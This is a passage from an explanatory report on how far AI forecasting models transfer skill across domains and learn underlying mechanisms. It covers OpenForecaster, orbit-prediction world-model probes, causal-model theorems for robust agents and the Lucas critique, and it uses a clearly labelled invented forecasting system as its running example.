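The final test used 302 questions written from five other outlets, so that the model couldn't succeed just by learning the habits of the original outlets. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 15 times as many parameters. Training also increased the share of questions it answered correctly, though some larger models still answered more of them correctly. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it improved but still did much worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

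These results come mostly from within one domain. The outlets and dates were new, but both the training and the test included politics. The results therefore show that practice on past news helps with later news, not that practice on economics helps with politics.

The format of the questions also limited what carried over. In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained one copy on 20,000 free-form questions, another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and a third on 10,000 of each. Free-form training raised accuracy on new free-form questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not help on yes-or-no questions. Training on yes-or-no questions helped with that format and did very little for free-form questions. The mixture gave the best balance between the two formats.

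Format may not fully explain the difference, since the free-form questions came from Forbes articles and the others from the betting site Manifold. Still, a developer who trained the invented system to forecast inflation as a number shouldn't assume it would be equally good at yes-or-no questions, even about inflation.

Training can also make a model worse at forecasting, as happened when the researchers trained a copy on 30,000 unfiltered questions. Over 40% of the questions that had passed the first checks contained their own answers. Such leaks inflate a forecaster's score when they appear in a test. In training, the researchers suggest, they taught the model a shortcut, perhaps looking for the answer in the question, which is useless when the answer isn't there. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved the model, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved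 it more.

The model's forecasts about events up to 2028 also became somewhat more consistent with one another. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but a table in its appendix gives only 15% and 4%. The same table shows that the probabilities of an event and its opposite became less consistent. With this problem, the invented system might give a coalition a 60% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of falling.

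### Calibration and political knowledge

After training on forecasting, OpenForecaster's stated confidence was closer to how often it was right on three tests that don't involve predicting the future: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions from many subjects). This improvement in calibration is the clearest sign that something carried over to other domains.

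Better calibration can make a model a more useful political forecaster without adding to its knowledge of politics. Suppose that before its economic training, the invented system gets 15 of the 20 political questions right and gives each answer a probability of 95%. Its Brier score is 0.2275. The economic training reduces its overconfidence, so it now gives the same answers a probability of 75%, and its score improves to 0.1875.

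The number of right answers can rise only if some probabilities cross 50%. Lowering confidence from 95% to 75% can't explain a rise, because both forecasts favour the same side. New knowledge could move probabilities across 50%, but so could correcting a general bias. A system that expected dramatic events too often might learn from economic data that most things change slowly, and so switch several political answers from yes to no.

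To check how much of an improvement is just calibration, a tester can adjust the original model's confidence. The usual method, temperature scaling, makes all its probabilities more or less extreme using a single number chosen on separate questions. If the adjusted original does as well as the trained model, the training probably improved little besides calibration.

### From sports to healthcare

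Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between two domains in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a language model write short scenarios in which a few results give clues about something hidden. In one sports scenario, pairs of divers win and lose several rounds, and the questions are about how skilled one diver is and who would win a new round.

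A language model then turned each scenario into a probabilistic program, code that describes how hidden quantities, such as skill and tiredness, could have produced the results. Running the program gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, to match these probabilities. The full dataset has 14,912 scenarios, about a third each from sports, healthcare and a general category.

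A version of Llama trained only on sports made substantially smaller errors on healthcare scenarios than the original model did, so some of what it learned evidently carried over. Training on all three categories reduced the errors further.

However, the problems in the two domains have a similar structure. In one healthcare scenario, two doctors' patients go through three stress tests. Each time, seven patients respond better than seven others, and the model has to estimate how one patient ranks for insulin sensitivity. Replacing "responded better" with "won" would turn this into a sports tournament. Scenarios in all three categories also have three or four results and four questions of the same types. The study shows that the skill doesn't depend on sporting vocabulary, but leaves open whether it would carry over to problems with a different structure.

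Some political questions have a similar structure. Estimating a prime minister's support from three votes in parliament, each with different factions absent, is much like estimating a diver's skill from rounds with different partners. Predicting whether a court will annul an election has less in common with the diving problem.

The measure of error is also a concern because Zhang and colleagues treat the programs' answers as correct. A smaller error therefore means closer agreement with code that a language model wrote, not necessarily with what happens to real patients. Some of that code looks doubtful. In one published example, the program gives a pickleball pair no chance of narrowly winning a match, though nothing in the scenario rules it out. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the original Llama on this measure, which could be because it reasoned poorly or because it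 reasonably disagreed with the programs. People's answers to sports scenarios provide independent evidence. After training, the model's estimates followed those answers more closely, and R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) rose from 0.51 to 0.78.

The study also includes the calibration check. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the trained Llama's accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.281 to 0.112. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment, reduced the original model's gap to 0.100 without the training, and combining the two reduced it to 0.069. The training therefore helped, but temperature scaling alone could provide most of the improvement on this exam. On OpenEstimate, a test of estimating real-world quantities, the average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3, which is better evidence that the estimates themselves changed.

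### From text to numbers

Skill can also carry over from language to numerical series, which affects what counts as an economic model. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, adapted a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast numbers. They sorted the values of each series into 1,024 bins and had the model predict the next bin as it would the next word. They also trained a network with the same architecture from random weights, so it had never processed text.

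The network with random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained language model to reach the same forecasting error. When the researchers froze the main body of the language model and trained only the parts that take in and give out numbers, the random network still needed 2.3 times as many steps. It eventually became competitive, so language pretraining mostly saved training time.

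Roger and colleagues argue that training on text helps a model forecast numerical series for reasons that are "geometric rather than semantic". On their account, text contains repetition, gradual change and sudden breaks, and a model that learns to continue text develops internal patterns that also suit series with these features. To test this, they ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the unadapted language model, used a simple weighted sum to turn its internal activity into curves, and found the closest matches to these curves in a bank of 10,000 real series. The matches included 686 different series, compared with 54 when the network had random weights.

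The network also had features that responded to both kinds of data. One responded to isolated spikes in a series and to accounts of naval battles that gave the time of each event. A network could use such a feature to forecast a sudden fall in a government's approval rating without any information about what a government is.

The evidence suggests that a developer should report what a numerical model was trained on before its economic training, but it comes from one small model and one collection of series, and earlier studies disagree about whether language pretraining helps with numerical forecasting at all. A language model may also lose its political knowledge when it is trained to forecast numbers. As Roger and colleagues trained their language model on numbers, it became much worse at predicting text, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

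### Measuring transfer

A statement that skill carried over needs a number, and the raw error in the new domain isn't enough. A Brier score of 0.21 might be excellent for close elections and poor for routine votes in parliament. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define measures that address this:

- Transfer error is the average error in a new domain of a model fitted only on data from other domains.
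- Normalised transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any method in a chosen set achieves when fitted to the new domain's own data.
- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the same model's error when refitted to the new domain's own data.

Suppose the invented system scores 0.21 on political questions after training only on economic ones. The best method fitted to those political questions scores 0.15, and the system would score 0.18 if fitted to them. Its normalised transfer error is 0.21 / 0.15 = 1.4, and its transfer deterioration is 0.21 / 0.18, or about 1.17. A value of 1 would mean that data from the new domain offered no advantage.

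Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to choices about risk. Participants in the experiments stated the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100. The researchers treated each group of participants as a domain. They fitted models to some groups, used them to predict the answers of others, and repeated this with different splits to see how widely the errors varied.

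One of the economic models was prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. One of the flexible methods was a random forest, the combination of decision trees that appeared in the civil war studies. When the training and test data came from the same group, the flexible methods were slightly more accurate for most groups. Across groups, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the normalised transfer error, which form an 81% forecast interval for a new group, were:

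| Model | Normalised transfer error |
|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 |

Both methods transferred almost perfectly at their best, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse than the other method's, with errors more than six times the best achievable.

The random forest could cope with new people but had trouble with new lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the intervals were nearly identical for all the methods.

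A random forest divides the lotteries in its training data into regions and predicts roughly the average answer in each. Suppose the training data contain no prize above $100, and people value a 50% chance of $100 at $42. The forest has no separate region for a 50% chance of $1,000, so it will predict something close to $42. An economic model uses a formula instead. In a simple version that Liang gives, a chance p of winning z is worth p^(1/α) × z, where α measures the attitude to risk. With α = 0.8, the formula gives $42 for the smaller prize and $420 for the larger one. The formula could be wrong about large prizes, but its answer is at least sensible.

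For the invented system, the range of circumstances in the training data may therefore matter more than whether the model has economic theory built in. If inflation was between 1% and 6% in both the training data and the political questions, a flexible model might transfer as well as a structured one. But if a question concerns a country with 80% inflation, the flexible model may treat that country as if its inflation were 6%.

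The method assumes that the kind of outcome stays the same across domains, as it does when every participant names a sum of money. An inflation rate and a minister's resignation are different kinds of outcome, so a tester would first have to turn both into yes-or-no questions. The basic version also assumes that the new domain is a random draw from the same collection as the training domains. That is reasonable when the new domain is another group of participants, but much less so when it is politics and the training domains are all economic series. Andrews and colleagues offer a modified version for new domains that come from a different collection.

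### Testing before and after economic training

The most useful missing evidence in the invented case is how the system did before its economic training. A tester would give the same economic and political questions to the earlier and later versions, with the same prompts and search results, on events that neither could have learned about in advance. The invented Brier scores in this table all end with the same result, 15 right answers at 75% confidence, which is 0.19 after rounding:

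| What happened | Economic score, before and after | Political score, before and after | Political answers right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.24, 0.19 | 12, 15 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.19 | 15, 15 |
| Better calibration only | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.23, 0.19 | 15, 15 |
| Forgetting | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.19 | 16, 15 |

Someone who saw only the later version could not tell these cases apart. In the first row, economic training improved the political forecasts almost as much as the economic ones. In the second, the system was just as good at politics before the training. In the last, the training made its political forecasts worse, but its developer might present the 15 right answers as proof of generalisation.

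Twenty questions would again be far too few. If the change in squared error from the earlier version to the later one has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, a tester needs about 125 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.05, and nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02.

Even in the first row, the improvement may not come from learning economics, because the training also gave the system practice at stating probabilities and answering in the right format. To separate these effects, the developer could train another copy on the same number of questions about subjects such as weather and sport. If that copy's political score improves from 0.24 to 0.20, ordinary forecasting practice explains 0.04 of the 0.05 improvement, and economics adds at most 0.01.

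Since economic reports also discuss politics, the developer could remove those passages, repeat the training and see how much of the improvement in political forecasting remains. If most of it disappears, the improvement came mainly from the political passages.

The two subjects may also differ in how predictable they are, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Liang describes a measure called completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a simple rule that a model achieves:

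completeness = (simple rule's error − model's error) / (simple rule's error − best achievable error)

If a simple rule scores 0.23 on both subjects, and the best achievable scores are 0.10 for economics and 0.17 for politics, the trained system's completeness is 38% in economics and 67% in politics. Its Brier score is better in economics but closer to the best achievable score in politics. These percentages are rough because the best achievable score is usually an estimate.

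Researchers could run much of this experiment with existing material, because Chandak and colleagues have released OpenForecaster's questions, code and models. They could sort the 52,183 questions by subject, train one copy of the original model on the economic questions and another on an equal number about sport, then test the original and both copies on political questions. The full training run took about 1,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, which a university could provide.

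A numerical model trained from scratch needs a different starting point for the comparison, because an untrained network produces meaningless forecasts. MACROCAST, the small economic model trained on simulated data, learned from general artificial series before its economic stage. A copy saved between the two stages could serve as the "before" version. If that copy forecast approval ratings as well as the finished model, the finished model's skill at forecasting them would have come from the general series.

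Skill may transfer without a world model, which is an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data. Much simpler things can also carry over, such as a habit of expecting most things to stay as they are.

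## Does accurate prediction show that a system has learned the underlying mechanism?

In the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions accurately. He couldn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. A system that predicts elections could, like Kepler, have found a pattern that works without having learned what produces it.

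*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. Orbits are a good test case because the mechanism behind them is known exactly, which is never the case in politics.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. To make coordinates resemble words, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol.

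The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts the planet won't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The researchers started with the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

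A larger version used 10,000 simulated systems. For each test orbit, the training data included the true force at two points. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to adjust for distance. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces in five samples. They got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. As a check, they ran the same search on the output of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

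Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but this may read too much into the formulas. The five samples were random draws from one set of test orbits, so if the predicted forces followed no simple law, the search would probably fit a different odd formula to each draw. On either interpretation, the network predicted orbits almost perfectly without a usable law of gravity.

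Three leading language models from mid-2025 also did badly on a small version of the task, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. They had the true values for only 10 of 450 points per orbit, and the prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Current models are much stronger, so this result is weak evidence about them.

### The inductive bias probe

A network's failure at one task, such as predicting forces, doesn't show what it has learned instead. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a more general test, based on inductive bias. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to extend the examples by some rules rather than others. If a system has learned how a world works, it should extend new examples according to the states of that world.

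The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

1. The researcher postulates a world model, which here means a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. The researcher invents a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state.
3. A fresh copy of the system trains on this dataset and then makes predictions for new inputs.
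4. The researcher repeats this with many invented datasets. Vafa and colleagues used 100, with 100 examples each.
5. The researcher checks whether the predictions follow the states.

There is no single right answer in step 5, because several rules could fit each small dataset. What matters is whether the system's predictions treat inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. When the outputs are 0 or 1, two measures capture this:

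- Respecting state is the share of same-state pairs of inputs that receive the same prediction, averaged over the datasets.
- Distinguishing state is 1 minus the share of different-state pairs that receive the same prediction.

One of the worlds in the study is a line of positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each input is a list of moves. "Right, right" (A) and "right, right, right, left" (B) both end at position 3. "Right" (C) and "right, right, left" (D) both end at position 2. This invented example has four datasets, each of which gives every position an arbitrary label:

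| Dataset | True label of position 3 | True label of position 2 | Predictions for A, B | Predictions for C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The predictions agree in seven of the eight same-state comparisons (two per dataset), so the system scores 0.875 for respecting state. They differ in ten of the 16 different-state comparisons, so it scores 0.625 for distinguishing state. A perfect system would score 1 and 0.75, because the fourth dataset happens to give both positions the same label. A system that always predicted 0 would score 1 and 0, so neither measure is enough alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

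When tested with a version of the probe for continuous values, the orbit network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Another test used networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game whose state is the arrangement of pieces. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Its rescaled scores were 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had made it worse at telling boards apart.

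A likely reason is that the trained network groups boards by which moves are legal next. Two boards can differ in many squares and still allow the same moves, and predicting moves doesn't require telling them apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Similarly, a system trained to predict whether governments survive the month might not distinguish a popular government from an unpopular one with a secure majority.

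Training can still be useful when the score is weak. Training the transformer to predict moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% on a new task, judging which player had more pieces on the board.

### A design that did learn forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and found three problems with the design.

The first problem was the use of 7,000 bins to represent coordinates. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, so it had to learn how the bins were arranged from examples. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this arrangement only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. In its internal representation, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without reliable positions, the network couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces. The researchers replaced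 the bins with continuous coordinates.

This created a second problem, because small errors in continuous predictions build up. After a few dozen steps, the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, since the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs.

The third was the length of the window, the number of past positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, if the time steps are short, the next position is approximately:

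next = 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. If a coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10, a straight line would take it to 1.20. If the next value is 1.18, gravity accounts for the 0.02 difference. A network that has only the last two positions must therefore calculate something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

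Liu and colleagues trained networks with different windows and checked how well a simple weighted sum of each network's internal activity matched the true forces and the shape of the ellipse:

| | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Match with forces (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Match with the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy of long forecasts | Lower | Higher |

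So the original failure came from that particular design, and training a network to predict doesn't in itself prevent it from learning a mechanism. But accuracy is still a poor guide to whether it has learned one. The curve-fitting network forecast better because it was less sensitive to noise, so anyone who chose between the two networks by their scores would have picked the one that hadn't learned the forces.

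The difference should matter when something unusual happens. If a collision changed a planet's speed, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep predicting the old orbit for some time, while a network that uses only the last two positions would predict the new orbit almost at once. Liu and colleagues expect networks that learn mechanisms to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this.

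They also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so it isn't clear whether the short-window network would learn new tasks about forces from a few examples. Their task was easier too, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass from half to five times that of the sun. A window of two could not have worked on that task, because two positions aren't enough to determine the star's mass.

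The researchers describe their assumptions as minimal, but they chose a window of two because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. Nobody has an equivalent equation for coalitions. A party might leave a government because of last week's vote or a betrayal ten years ago, so shortening the window to encourage the system to learn a mechanism could remove the information that matters.

### When good decisions require a causal model

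The orbit experiments show that a system can predict accurately under familiar conditions without having learned the underlying mechanism. But *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a decision-maker with low regret across a large enough set of distributional shifts, or changes in conditions, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

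Regret is how much worse a system does, on average, than the best possible decision rule. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the best possible decision rule would get 85% of the questions right, a system that gets 75% right has a regret of 0.10.

A distributional shift is a change in the process that generates the data, so that cases occur with different probabilities than in training. The theorem covers shifts that someone could cause by intervening on a variable, for example by holding inflation at 2% or raising it three percentage points above what it would otherwise have been. It also covers mixtures, in which one of two interventions is chosen at random.

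A causal model consists of a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Researchers can use it to work out what an intervention would do, which they can't do from correlations alone.

If the regret is zero under every mixture of such interventions, a tester could reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the payoff from the system's decisions alone. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under any of these interventions.

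The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff. This is reasonable for a private forecast, but a published forecast that a government will fall could help to bring it down.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If one answer were always best, the system wouldn't need to learn anything.
- The system is told which intervention has taken place.
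- The tester knows the payoff rule and works with a set of variables that includes every common cause of any two of them.

It also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of payoffs but never their average.

### How the proof works

The proof finds where the system switches from one answer to another. Suppose a tester wants to know the probability p that a government will fall if someone forces petrol prices up. The system must answer "falls" or "survives", and a right answer earns 1 point.

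The tester describes a lottery to the system. Someone forces petrol prices up. With probability q, events then take their course; otherwise, someone also guarantees that the government survives. The chance that the government falls is q × p, where p is the chance that it falls if events take their course after the price rise. The best answer is "survives" when q is 0 and, provided that p is above 0.5, switches to "falls" as q rises past the point where q × p = 0.5. If the system switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

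The tester then repeats the procedure with petrol prices forced down. If p is now 0.3, the price of petrol affects the government's chances. (For probabilities below 0.5, the lottery guarantees that the government falls instead.) The tester can recover the whole diagram by working backwards from the payoff in this way, first to its direct causes and then to the causes of those.

A system with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch a little early or late, anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the tester's estimate of p would be between 0.76 and 0.84. That is precise enough to detect the large effect of petrol prices in this example, but not an influence that moved the probability from 0.80 to 0.78.

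### Extensions and objections

Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to systems whose actions affect their environment. This would include a forecaster whose predictions influence politicians.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about new goals in one unchanged environment. A system that can reliably achieve long sequences of goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result. They also proved that a system concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned this, even if it always acts perfectly. They add that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The invented system answers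 separate questions and pursues no sequence of goals, so the theorem about goals doesn't apply to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this theorem to environments that the system can only partly observe and to systems that act partly at random, though a tester can recover only a less accurate model from a randomised system.

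The assumption that the system is told about the intervention looks especially unrealistic. The blog post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real decision-makers have to discover changes through their senses. One of the theorem's two authors replied in the comments that managing without being told is strictly harder, so a system that can do it must also have learned a causal model.

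Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied systems that must work out from experience which environment they are in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions, a system that does well in both must have stored something that tells them apart. Likewise, if two countries have the same economic figures but only one has banned its opposition, a system that forecasts both correctly must have stored something that distinguishes them. A label such as "country B" would be enough, and that is much less than a causal model. Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions to show that a tester could recover how each environment works.

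A more basic objection in the blog post is that the theorem describes a system's behaviour, not its internal structure. A tester can reconstruct a causal model from the system's decisions, but the system may not contain or use anything like that model. The reconstruction also depends on which variables the tester chooses. The same system could yield one diagram about salt intake and blood pressure and another about diet and life expectancy. The uncertainty about internal structure is less of a problem for the behavioural definition of understanding motives, but the choice of variables still matters, because a diagram without beliefs or aims can't show whether a system predicts their effects.

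*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that if a system is competent at only some of the goals in a set, its behaviour may fit several environments equally well, so a tester can't tell from the behaviour alone which one it has learned. However, Richens and colleagues found in a small simulated environment that they could recover a fairly accurate model from a system that failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

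### What one successful transfer shows

The theorem does not show that the system in the invented case learned what causes political events, even though it did well after moving from economics to politics. The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and the move to politics is at most one shift. With only ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether prices are rising or an election is near, there are 59,049 combinations of leaving each one alone, forcing it to "yes" or forcing it to "no".

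Going from inflation forecasts to questions about resignations may not count as a shift in the theorem's sense. Richens and Everitt keep the payoff fixed and change the environment, and they explicitly exclude changes to what the system has to predict. A closer match would be to keep asking about resignations while changing the circumstances, for instance with a new voting system, a free press that becomes censored, or a central bank that loses its independence.

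Even a partial set of shifts provides some evidence, and Richens and Everitt expect systems that cope with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. How much a tester can conclude depends on how well a shortcut would do. Suppose that a system with a causal model would pass a given test 90% of the time, and one that relies on a shortcut would pass 70% of the time. Passing one test multiplies the odds that the system has a causal model rather than a shortcut by only about 1.3, and passing ten independent tests multiplies them by about 12. If the tester instead picks circumstances in which the shortcut would pass only 30% of the time, passing three independent tests multiplies the odds by 27. A few well-chosen shifts therefore provide more evidence than a long list of similar elections.

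The theorem also limits what a system can learn from economic series alone. Suppose that a government's approval falls whenever its borrowing costs rise. Unpopularity might worry investors, or higher borrowing costs might force unpopular spending cuts. Both explanations can produce the same historical data, but they lead to different predictions if the central bank intervenes to hold borrowing costs down. A system that can't tell them apart from its training data can't be right under every such intervention. The order of events sometimes helps, but approval and borrowing costs may both respond to the same news on the same day. A numerical model has little other evidence to learn from. A language model can also learn from written accounts of experiments, policy changes and politicians' reasons, so it is more plausible that it has causal knowledge.

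### An inductive bias probe for politics

The inductive bias probe is another way to test the invented system. It needs a list of states but not a law that connects them to real outcomes, so the lack of an agreed law of politics comparable to Newton's doesn't rule it out. For Othello, the researchers only had to specify which sequences of moves lead to the same board.

A tester could start with three facts about a coalition: whether the junior partner expects to gain seats in an early election, whether it could join a different government, and whether the budget has passed. These give eight possible combinations, or states. The tester writes 25 short descriptions of each state, varying the country, party names and tone, and randomly assigns each state a label, "red" or "blue". The tester trains a copy of the system on 50 of the 200 descriptions and their labels, has it label the rest, and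 repeats this with 100 different random labellings.

If the system has learned to group political situations by these facts, it should give the same label to descriptions of the same political state, whether they are about Denmark or Peru. It will score poorly if it applies the labels according to country or how gloomy the text sounds. The labels are invented, so remembering what happened to a real coalition won't help. For a numerical model, the tester would have to define the states using data series such as approval and inflation.

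The hard part is agreeing on the states. One political scientist might regard seats and ambitions as enough, and another might add ideology or personal loyalty. A low score could mean that the system has no political world model, or that its model is better than the tester's. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that someone has already specified.

A tester can reduce this problem by running the probe with several rival lists of states, such as one of parties' aims and options, one of economic conditions, and one of surface features like country and tone. Comparing the system's scores would show which list best describes how it groups political situations. Running the same probe on the system as it was before its economic training would show whether that training changed the grouping.

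A high score for aims and options would be encouraging but incomplete evidence that the system has learned the mechanism, because the probe tests only how the system groups situations. The system could group together all junior coalition partners that expect to gain seats and still wrongly predict that they will stay in government. Testing whether it gets the consequences right requires changing what people stand to gain or lose and comparing the system's predictions with what those people do.

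## Do predictions hold when policy changes people's incentives?

When a government changes a tax, a benefit or a subsidy, it also changes what people stand to gain or lose. In the 1970s, economists found that such changes can make a forecasting model inaccurate even if it has worked for years.

The best-known case involves the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. The pattern was strong in data from the 1950s and 1960s, and many policymakers therefore believed they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment both rose, a combination called stagflation.

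### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The forecasting models of his time were largely reduced-form models, meaning economists fitted them to observed correlations without representing what produced those correlations. The correlations come from people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect to happen. If a new policy changes their expectations, they decide differently and the old correlations stop holding. A structural model is meant to avoid this problem by representing people's aims, beliefs and constraints and deriving their behaviour from them.

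In Lucas's notation, slightly simplified, a reduced-form model has this form:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy, xₜ is policy, εₜ is a random shock, and θ stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data. Economists compared policies by changing x and keeping θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ depends on the government's policy rule, so a forecaster needs to know how θ changes with that rule.

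His model of the Phillips curve illustrates the problem. Sellers know the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price goes up, they can't tell whether customers want more of the product, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are rising together, which wouldn't. On average, they therefore produce more only when inflation is higher than they expected:

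output above normal = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and sellers expect inflation of 2%, its past average. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. Someone who plots the past figures will find a dependable link between inflation and output, and predict that if the government keeps inflation at 4%, output will stay 1% above normal. But sellers come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears, since 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0.

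Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas examined a study of investment tax credits that treated every credit as permanent. Firms that expect a credit to expire have a reason to invest while it lasts. He calculated that a credit typically off for five years and then on for one would increase the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the study's method implied. He acknowledged that the figure would be lower if firms take longer than a year to adjust.

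Lucas didn't dispute that reduced-form models were good at short-term forecasting. He also thought people's responses to a new policy were predictable only when they understood it. If officials act without an announced pattern, people work out slowly and unevenly what is happening, and no model can forecast how they will react. A system may therefore have a good model of motives even if it fails to predict the response to a policy nobody understood.

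The critique also doesn't prove that changed expectations were the main cause of stagflation. Oil prices jumped in the 1970s too, and many Keynesian economists thought stagflation was mostly due to causes other than expectations.

### Why a policy change is a natural test

A new policy actually changes people's beliefs and constraints, as a test of understanding motives requires. The training data still contain correlations from the old policy, so a system that relies on those correlations will predict the old behaviour. The theorem on causal models also covers policy changes, which occur in practice, unlike most of the interventions it covers.

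However, a forecaster can sometimes predict the effect of a new policy without a full account of motives. *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2024) shows that in a large family of simplified macroeconomic models, economists can work out what would happen under a different policy rule using only a good reduced-form forecast and the measured effect of policy shocks, such as unexpected changes in interest rates. For example, an economist who knows how a surprise rate rise affects inflation can use a suitable series of such surprises to imitate a stricter central bank.

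A correct prediction about a new interest-rate rule might therefore come from the record of past surprises. That record provides less evidence about changes that are meant to last for many years or have no precedent, so those changes are better tests of whether a system represents motives.

### A neural network in a simulated economy

Real policy changes are rare and hard to interpret, so some economists have used simulated economies, where they can calculate the right answer for any policy. In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas trained a transformer on data from a New Keynesian model, a standard structural model in which households and firms look ahead, firms can't adjust prices freely, and the central bank sets interest rates by a rule. The Lucas critique applies to this model by construction.

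Gupta and Imas simulated the economy with many different parameters, including those that describe policy, and held some combinations out of training. The network predicted output, inflation and the interest rate over 50 periods for these unseen economies. Its forecasts almost matched the true paths but slightly underestimated the extremes.

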